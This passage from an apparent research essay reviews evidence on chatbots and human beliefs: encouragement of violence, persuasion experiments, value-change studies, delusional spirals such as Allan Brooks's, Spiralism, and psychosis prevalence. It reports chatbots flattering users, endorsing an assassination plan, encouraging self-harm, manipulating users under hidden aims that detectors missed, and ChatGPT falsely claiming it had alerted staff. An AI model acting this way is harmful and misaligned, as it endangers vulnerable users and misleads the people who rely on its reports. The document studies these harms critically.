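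A recruiter could also intervene when someone hesitated. In July 2016 a Syrian man who planned to bomb a music festival in Ansbach, Germany, messaged a contact that he could not get in. The contact told him to go to a restaurant instead and said that he himself would do it even for two people. The man blew himself up outside, injuring 15.

Chatbots can give encouragement of this kind without a recruiter. Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II wise. On Christmas Day 2021, police found him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Before he used the app, he had already tried to get military jobs that would bring him close to the royal family. The chatbot seems to have strengthened an intention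 he already had through what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting in western Canada killed eight people in 2026. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Mother Jones investigation that found the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. According to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, OpenAI blocked the account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police. The company now faces a lawsuit (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*).

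Counts of such cases vary with their criteria. Tech Against Terrorism, quoted by Novinky.cz, links over 70 deaths to more than 30 known cases of violence planned or carried out with AI. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) cites a database of 19 deaths connected to AI use between January 2025 and July 2026. It mentions at least a dozen suicides, two murders and a mass shooting in which people have named a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor.

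People can use a chatbot to plan an attack that it did not inspire. McHugh describes a hired killer who in 1993 followed at least 20 instructions from a manual for hit men, but whose motive was money. Months of sympathetic conversation with a chatbot could turn a vague fantasy into a plan, as the contact in Ansbach strengthened a wavering bomber's resolve. But nobody knows what the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have done without ChatGPT, and the known cases are better evidence of help and encouragement than of changed values.

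### Leaving

Terrorism researchers distinguish disengagement (giving up violence) from deradicalization (giving up the beliefs behind it). Programs usually aim for both, but their staff can observe only disengagement. Usman Khan, who had gone to prison in Britain for a terrorist plot, completed two programs meant to change his outlook, but he had shown the staff what Kelman would call compliance. In November 2019 he killed two people at a London event for a prison education project that had supported him.

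Better evidence comes from Sri Lanka, where the government detained thousands of Tamil Tigers after defeating them in 2009. Webber and colleagues (2018) studied about 600 detainees. Those who received a full program of job training, education, counseling and family contact became less extreme over a year than those who received little of it. The detainees had reason to please their captors, but extremism was also low among people who had already gone home. The Tigers had lost the war by then, which may have made their cause easier to abandon. EXIT-Deutschland, which helps German neo-Nazis leave their movement, reports that about 3 percent return. Its clients sought its help, so this figure doesn't measure how well the program would work on anyone else.

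Many people leave extremist groups without a deradicalization program. Altier and colleagues (2017) examined 87 autobiographical accounts of involvement in terrorism. Disappointment with the group's actions, quarrels with other members and exhaustion were more often reasons for leaving than loss of belief in the ideology or the appeal of a family or job outside the group.

QAnon followers did not live in a camp, so they could not leave because they had tired of life there. The evidence on how they did leave is mostly anecdotal. Jitarth Jadeja, an Australian, followed Q for about two years and drew his father into the theory. He had already begun to doubt it when, in 2019, he learned that Trump had often used a phrase that followers took as a signal to them. That fact was decisive, and he stopped believing the rest of the theory.

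On the Reddit forum QAnonCasualties, many relatives of believers described losing a parent or spouse after months of arguing, though people whose relatives quietly lost interest had less reason to post. Counselors often advise families to keep in touch and avoid debating the theory, so that a follower who begins to doubt has someone to turn to. The advice is plausible, since Darrow recovered with the help of a woman who mostly listened. But no representative study seems to have counted how often people left QAnon because of relationships rather than evidence. Experiments in which conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs suggest that arguments can work too.

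Even close relatives could not always end this kind of contact. Alex's grandmother confronted the man in Britain, who promised to leave her granddaughter alone. Alex gave her family the passwords to her accounts, but later began writing to him again.

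## Experiments on persuasion and value change by AI

Changing people's social media feeds for several weeks barely shifted the average user's political views. In randomized experiments with tens of thousands of people, talking with an AI for ten minutes shifted opinions much more, at least for a while.

The experiments concern policy attitudes, factual beliefs and values. A policy attitude is a view about what should happen, such as whether the government should raise a tax. A factual belief is a view about what is true, such as whether someone staged an assassination attempt. Values are general priorities that people apply to many questions. Attitudes and beliefs can change a good deal while values stay the same. There is much less evidence about values than about attitudes and beliefs.

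### What makes an AI persuasive

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement before and after. They needed only two exchanges to get paid but averaged seven, which took about nine minutes. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

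Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. In the most effective method, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model which replies change people's minds. The persuading model then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the second model picked the most promising one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the same as that of a much larger version of GPT-4o.

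Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight instructions for the model. The most effective, to offer facts and evidence, was 27 percent more persuasive than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3). Some psychologically subtler strategies, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values), did worse than the simple instruction. The prison instructor who asked a priest about his servant was doing something similar to moral reframing, but he was working on a prisoner and had as many months as he needed, while the models had a few minutes.

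Personalization added only 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. This bears on Lemov's idea of hyper-persuasion, which relies on chatbots having information about their users. The models in this study had each participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. The result is good evidence that this kind of targeting adds little, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year.

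The more persuasive models were also less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when its instructions called for facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people, since one model that was told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because models that make many claims in a conversation run out of well-supported ones.

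### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose their issues, and paid them to do research. They also held a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

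| Persuader | Effect on agreement with a policy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

An effect in percentage points is a difference between two averages. Suppose people who chat with an AI about a neutral subject rate a policy 50 out of 100 on average afterward, and similar people who talk with the persuasive AI rate it 62.9. The effect is 12.9 points, but this does not mean that 12.9 percent of them changed sides. The average would be the same if everyone moved by 12.9 points, or if a quarter moved by about 52 points and the rest did not move.

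For the coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally answered in less than a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

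In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. The 2025 study had found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Most of the effect wore off in both studies, but they used different models, so their figures can't be combined to show how quickly it fades.

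Kelman's categories do not fit this pattern well. The participants were probably not just complying, since nobody could reward or punish them, and they had no relationship with the AI that could have ended and caused the effect to fade. Perhaps they found the arguments convincing and then forgot most of them. An opinion that depends on a dozen unfamiliar facts may fade once the person forgets those facts, unless it also fits something the person already cares about.

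The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They worked with a British firm whose canvassers had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers' conversations nor the AI's had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type to strangers, whereas they usually meet people in person. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also a much smaller sacrifice than the Unification Church asked of its recruits.

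AI can shift opinions through speech as well as text. In a voice experiment with about 600 people, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations changed opinions, in one condition even among people who had started out opposed.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI could substantially reduce belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the reduction lasted. In follow-up experiments, the effect came mostly from facts and evidence, and the arguments also worked when people believed a human expert was making them.

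This approach can lower belief in conspiracy theories even just after a shocking event, when the lack of known facts should make it least useful. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. About 1,500 Americans who suspected a conspiracy described their theory and then talked with an AI that argued against it, talked with an AI about something else, or read a list of the known facts. The debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with the list. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more often urged people to be patient and asked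 what would change their minds.

The evidence that the debunking made people generally less suspicious is mixed. Two months later, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was charged with attempted assassination. People who had been through the first debunking had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden. The debunking in the Kirk experiment made no difference to what people believed about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, but those who had gone through it scored about 3 points lower on general questions about secret plots a month later.

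Conversations with an AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), almost 4,000 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had nearly the same effects and rarely refused. Participants found the AI that promoted the theory more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They had picked theories they already found half plausible, so this AI was encouraging suspicions that the other contradicted.

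One participant began 49 percent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behavior. After talking with the AI, this person was 99 percent sure. After a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims, the figure fell to 10 percent. On average, too, the correction left people less convinced than they had been at the start. It is reassuring that such beliefs can be undone so easily. But such large swings in one sitting also suggest that this person's rating did not measure a deep conviction. Conspiracy theories that people have built friendships around, as some QAnon followers did, may be much harder to shift in either direction.

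Debunking conspiracy theories did, however, produce large changes more often than promoting them, with 16 percent of people moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent for promotion. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as effective at debunking them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But whoever runs the model controls these safeguards, so a government or company that wanted to spread a falsehood could leave them out.

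People asking for advice may not realize that the AI is arguing for anything. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or benign. Scores from four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. A company that scans its chat logs for manipulative language could therefore miss the conversations that influence people most. The study measured beliefs only immediately after the conversations, so it cannot show whether the influence lasted.

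### Moral judgments and value priorities

Two experiments from 2026 came closer to measuring values, with seemingly opposite results. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reported shifts that lasted two weeks. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) found a shift that had disappeared by the next task in the same session.

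| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 in Hong Kong, of whom 47 returned | 200 in the United States |
| The AI's instructions | Push the person's rating up or down without saying so | Help the person think, without naming values or recommending anything |
| What people rated | How immoral particular acts were, from 1 to 9 | How much they resembled people with various priorities, from 1 to 6 |
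| Change right after the chat | About 0.5 points toward leniency or 1.25 toward strictness | 0.31 to 0.43 points toward personal interests |
| Second measurement | The same acts, two weeks later | A new dilemma and new questions, minutes later |
| Result | The change remained | The change was gone |

The participants in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. After rating each of the other four, they chatted with a neutral chatbot about something harmless, like whether they preferred cats or dogs. They liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found it no more convincing. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less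 than their ratings of the acts.

The result is hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. Someone who gives an act an 8 in an irritable moment will probably rate it lower on another day, whether or not anyone argues for leniency. In their supplement, Teng and colleagues looked separately at the acts that people had rated above 5 and had not discussed. These ratings held steady during the session but had fallen significantly two weeks later. The chatbot therefore seems to have caused the immediate shift, but some of the leniency at two weeks would probably have appeared without it. The shift toward strictness was larger but came from only 26 people.

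Rahman and colleagues asked participants to advise someone facing a real dilemma, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about their own priorities. They did this three times with different dilemmas, in a session that typically took about half an hour. The second time, three-quarters of them first talked the problem over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed text that AI had written. The conversations moved participants toward personal interests, mainly because participants gave more weight to things like achievement. They did not report caring much less about others. All three AI models moved people in nearly the same direction, although they had instructions to leave the recommendation to the participant. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference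 between the two groups was close to zero.

The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. Someone who has thought through a single case, such as the teacher with a ruler, may simply remember their verdict two weeks later. Rahman and colleagues used new questions every time, so participants could not repeat remembered answers. Their questionnaire also asked about general priorities, and talking about a job offer can bring ambition to mind for a few minutes without making anyone more ambitious. The experiments would be easier to reconcile if Teng and colleagues had also asked about new cases at the follow-up. If people had become more lenient about acts they never discussed, this would be evidence that their values had changed and not just a few verdicts.

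The studies also differed in aim, since the Hong Kong chatbot was meant to change a particular rating, while in the American study nobody was trying to change anything. The effects of deliberate attempts to change value priorities can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier half-hour exercise that was designed to make people care more about others and had effects that were still detectable after four weeks.

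An AI conversation with an open and benign aim also had a lasting effect. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried to increase people's intellectual humility, meaning their willingness to admit that they might be wrong. Most earlier attempts, including a five-week philosophy course, had failed. About 200 people discussed the idea with an AI that explained it, had them apply it to situations, and then asked them to come up with examples from their own lives. A similar number talked with an AI about something unrelated for the same amount of time.

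The humility group gained 0.19 points more than the other group on a seven-point questionnaire, and the difference was the same two weeks later. The average difference is small, but 14.5 percent of the humility group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5 percent of the other group. The main weakness is that the AI had just taught the humility group what a humble person would say, so some may have recognized the right answers on the questionnaire and given them again two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten would have stronger evidence if the same people had also changed their minds more readily in an argument.

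Still, the effect held up while the effect of political arguments faded. The participants had produced their own examples, much as QAnon followers worked out their own interpretations, and most people presumably already believed that being open-minded is good. Kelman would have expected a change like this to last, but two weeks is too short to tell whether it does.

### Longer contact and fewer ways out

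All the effects described so far came from one conversation or a few conversations on different subjects, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. The data that come closest to this are from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults each talked with the same AI once a week for four weeks about the same subject, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After every session, participants said how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their original arguments.

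The data could show whether participants reported more or less change over the weeks, but not how much of it the AI caused, because there was no comparison group. The paper also does not estimate any cumulative effect. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, so people who tired of the AI are missing. The platform also encouraged participants to challenge the AI, which someone seeking comfort from it is unlikely to do.

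The effect of talking to an AI for months depends on whether the effects of single conversations add up. In the 2026 study, one conversation about a policy still shifted opinion by 1.9 points several months later. If every conversation added as much as the first, ten would produce a shift of 19 points, enough to transform public opinion on most issues. But ten might have little more effect than one if the later ones only repeated familiar arguments. None of these experiments can show which is right. So far the evidence on months of contact comes mainly from the chat logs of users who came to harm, which have no comparison group. A company with a popular chatbot could test this by giving randomly chosen users slightly different versions for a year, but it would have to get their consent and measure their values before and after.

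The participants could also leave at any time, and in both political studies they could stop after two exchanges. None of them had to fear what the AI would do if they disagreed. Vincent could not leave his cell, and he faced chains if he stopped cooperating. No ethics committee would approve such an experiment with an AI in the cellmates' role. The persuasion experiments therefore don't show what AI could do to a prisoner, or to a woman whose partner controls her phone.

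The AI also did not control what else participants read or heard. They talked with it for a few minutes and went back to their families, newspapers and search engines, which may be part of the reason the effects faded. The person who became 99 percent sure about the chemicals changed course because the researchers arranged a correction. Nobody would have arranged one in a prison cell, or in a country where the same government runs the chatbot and the news.

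## Delusional spirals and spiralism among chatbot users

Most participants in the persuasion experiments talked with an AI for only a few minutes. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours in under three weeks, and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics on which the world's safety depended. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for exchanges like this, in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user is nearly certain of it. Nobody was trying to convince Brooks of anything, unlike Vincent's interrogators and the Unification Church's recruiters, who wanted to change people's minds.

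### Allan Brooks and the number pi

Brooks was a 47-year-old divorced father of three with no history of mental illness. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he had used ChatGPT for years to write emails, find recipes and talk through his feelings after his marriage ended. On May 6 he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about it. He said that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Within 36 messages it was comparing his ideas to those of the most advanced thinkers in physics.

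Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he had never finished high school, it answered that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. He kept asking, and the psychiatrists Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues counted more than fifty reassurances. He also sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic.

ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and helped him run code he could not read. It then told him the theory had broken the encryption protecting banks and governments. On May 15 he warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, and wrote to cryptographers across North America. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him a security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking through the curtains for a black van.

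Brooks's older brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, which wrote a long reply on why he did not have delusions of grandeur and why his brother might think he did. Under milieu control in the Shanghai prison, Vincent heard only one side, whereas Brooks could talk to anyone he liked. But he took what people said back to the chatbot, and it explained their doubts away. By then he was spending more than ten hours a day on it and eating little, and his youngest son had told him in tears that he hated pi.

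Brooks had also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, which replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory was viable. Over the next week or so, ChatGPT claimed to decode a message from aliens, and it bothered Brooks that not even junior researchers had responded to the news. He asked Gemini again, this time describing the discovery neutrally as a hypothetical case, and Gemini said the chance that it was real was close to zero. He spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other until ChatGPT conceded that none of it was true.

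ChatGPT then told Brooks that it had reported the matter to OpenAI staff. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, found that it could not do this. Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages. ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86 percent of its messages and told him he was unique in 91 percent.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

Brooks was using GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had released in May 2024. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly, so training makes the chatbots more sycophantic. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on March 27, 2025, and on April 10 it let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. If Brooks mentioned feeling destined for something greater, ChatGPT could now return to the idea days later. Another update in late April made the model so flattering that users complained.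 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that it "glazes too much", and the company withdrew the update within days. Brooks's spiral began about a week after the withdrawal, so that update cannot have been the whole cause.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic. Some users had already held online funerals for companions they expected to lose. The company brought GPT-4o back within days after protests, then removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

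### Nineteen chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, or about 20,000 per person, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 features, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and used an AI model to check the messages for each one.

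More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy. (A chart in the paper shows more than 70 percent, apparently because it averages across users.) In 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, and in 21.2 percent it claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages.

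After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations. Such messages may have kept people talking, but people already infatuated with a chatbot would also talk longer and invite more of these messages. Researchers cannot use the logs to separate these explanations.

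When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, although one passage of the paper gives the figure as 17 percent. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

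These people volunteered because they had been harmed, so their logs can't be used to estimate how often chatbots harm people. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no comparison group of satisfied users. The lack of a comparison matters for the 80 percent figure because one of the markers of sycophancy is summing up what the user has said, which happened in 36.3 percent of the chatbots' messages. A chatbot helping with homework does this too. If its messages had nearly as many of the markers, sycophancy as measured here could not explain why these 19 people came to harm and most users do not. The labels are also approximate, since the AI that assigned them agreed with the majority of human raters about 78 percent of the time.

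### How agreement becomes certainty

Chat logs cannot show whether sycophancy alone could cause a spiral, since every user also had a history and a temperament. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, removed such differences by simulating a user who weighs evidence perfectly. Suppose she is unsure whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous, and it is in fact safe. She starts at 50 percent, and each round of conversation has four steps:

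1. She voices one of the two views, choosing in proportion to how far she believes each. At 50 percent she might say either. Once she is 90 percent sure of danger, she says "dangerous" nine times out of ten.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, and makes something up if neither fact will do.
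4. She adjusts her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

A fact that points toward danger would turn up 60 percent of the time if the vaccine were dangerous and 40 percent of the time if it were safe. Each such fact multiplies her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each fact pointing the other way divides them by 1.5, so the overall change in her odds depends only on how many more facts point one way than the other.

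| Net facts confirming the false view | Odds that it is true | Her confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60 percent |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84 percent |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96 percent |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9 percent |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2 percent |

Chandra and colleagues count it as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99 percent sure of the false view within 100 rounds, which takes twelve net confirmations. With an impartial chatbot, this happens to fewer than one user in 100, because most of the facts point toward the truth. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, it happens to about half of users. The chatbot confirms whichever view she happens to voice first, which raises her confidence in it to 60 percent and makes her more likely to voice it again. A second confirmation raises her confidence to 69 percent. The chatbot would have pushed her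 just as hard toward the truth if she had started there, since it has no goal of convincing her that the vaccine is dangerous.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts helps but does not solve the problem. If she says "dangerous", there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) that at least one of the two true facts supports her, and a chatbot that always picks the most agreeable fact will report it. An impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact only 40 percent of the time. Once a few chance results have made her fairly sure of danger, most of the true facts she hears will confirm it. Spirals are still rarer than with a chatbot that can invent facts, because 36 percent of the time neither fact supports her and the chatbot has to report an unwelcome one.

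Warning the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic also helps, because she then estimates from its replies how sycophantic it is and discounts its claims accordingly. She soon notices if it flatters her nearly all the time, but if it does so in half its replies or fewer, she still mistakes some flattery for evidence. Sycophancy is harder for her to detect when the chatbot selects true statements than when it invents false ones, so a chatbot that sticks to the truth misleads a forewarned user more often.

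The word "ideal" in the title needs some qualification. The trusting user reasons perfectly, but from a false assumption about the chatbot that causes most of the spirals. A forewarned user whose expectations about chatbots are right on average should be wrong only about one time in a hundred when she is 99 percent sure, so her spirals must be rare. Chandra and colleagues reply that rare spirals still matter when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Their simulated user also never talks to anyone else. Brooks did, and he escaped his spiral by asking someone else in a neutral way. But he had told ChatGPT that it was a "hype man" and then carried on for days, as a forewarned user in the model might.

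### Spiralism

Some users formed a movement around what their chatbots wrote, which Adele Lopez described in the September 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. In a typical case, a GPT-4o user reported in April that the chatbot had "awakened" as a character with its own name. In May the user posted long statements on Reddit by the character about its consciousness. Over the summer the user wrote a shrinking share of these posts, and perhaps founded a forum. Many users shared short texts meant to call up similar characters in other people's chatbots, or files from which another company's model could continue the same character. Spirals, recursion and self-awareness were constant themes in the writings, and Lopez calls their quasi-religious outlook Spiralism.

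Lopez manually reviewed hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands. She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, so she suspects the March 27 update to GPT-4o more than the notorious one in late April. The users she found often used cannabis or psychedelics heavily, had a mental illness or brain injury, or were interested in mysticism. But she worked mostly from public posts, with few full conversations, and did not count how many people with the same traits talked to GPT-4o without similar effects.

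She thinks psychosis was the exception and that some users came to no harm. She still calls most of the characters parasitic, because they reinforced false beliefs in their users and spread through those users. This could happen without the AI intending it. Suppose 1,000 users each develop a character with their chatbot, and ten of the characters happen to urge their users to publish. Someone searching Reddit will find those ten, and people who copy the published texts into their own chatbots will get more characters that urge publication.

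One commenter thought misplaced altruism explained the behavior better than parasitism. A person who sincerely believes a conscious being is trapped in a computer has an obvious reason to help it, and posting odd texts on Reddit is a small sacrifice. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches, without mentioning that Christians believe it. The commenter also found the style repulsively boring and doubted that liking it would be enough to motivate people without the belief. Lopez answered that good motives don't prevent harm, and that many users also enjoyed feeling important.

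Others were probably role-playing. A chatbot will readily continue a story about an awakening machine, and Lopez found the characters' plans for replacing civilization very silly. But role-play does not explain the behavior of James, a New Yorker who secretly spent $900 on a computer to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

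In Kelman's scheme, a belief that rests on a relationship should fade when the relationship ends. This could be tested in August 2025, when OpenAI ended many of these relationships at once. Lopez noticed that the movement cooled that month and that many users began posting about their old interests again. This looks like what Kelman calls identification, although some users may have been losing interest anyway, and others moved their characters to different models.

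### How common it is

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Any group of 800 million includes many people who are manic or psychotic in a given week, so the estimate does not show that ChatGPT made these users ill. In remarks quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warned that AI companies prefer to publish findings that reflect well on them.

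A study Anthropic published in January 2026 addresses values more directly. Its researchers used AI to search about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that could leave users' beliefs, values or actions less their own. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300 and of distorted value judgments in about one in 2,100. In the latter, a user might ask about a quarrel with a partner, and Claude might declare the partner toxic and tell the user what to care about. The researchers saw only the conversations, so they could estimate the risk but not how many people's values changed.

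Medical records give much lower numbers. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University's medical center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened. They consider this consistent with OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's is five times as high and covers one week of ordinary users, many of whom would never see a psychiatrist. In Denmark, according to PsyPost, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and identified 38 whom chatbots might have harmed in any way. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, told Neuroscience News that this was only "the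 tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that there are more cases, since doctors who never ask about chatbot use are unlikely to record it.

### Cause or existing illness

Most of the 28 patients in the Vanderbilt records had a psychiatric history, even though 17 were having their first psychotic episode. Twenty-five had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The reviewers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, but far more people were using chatbots by then.

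Individual cases differ in whether the user had other risk factors for delusions. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports on a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for advice about his life. Eight weeks later he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT had consistently confirmed these beliefs. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man they treated for mania set off by drugs, but his chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors. PsyPost describes a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic before but took stimulants and had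 a family history of mental illness.

Timing alone cannot show whether a chatbot caused a delusion. Early mania makes people talkative, sleepless and full of ideas, so someone who is already falling ill may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* notes that psychosis most often begins between the ages of 18 and 21 and that a breakup or a strong drug can trigger it in a vulnerable person. A chatbot may be another trigger, and unlike a breakup, it can keep supplying new material for the delusion every day.

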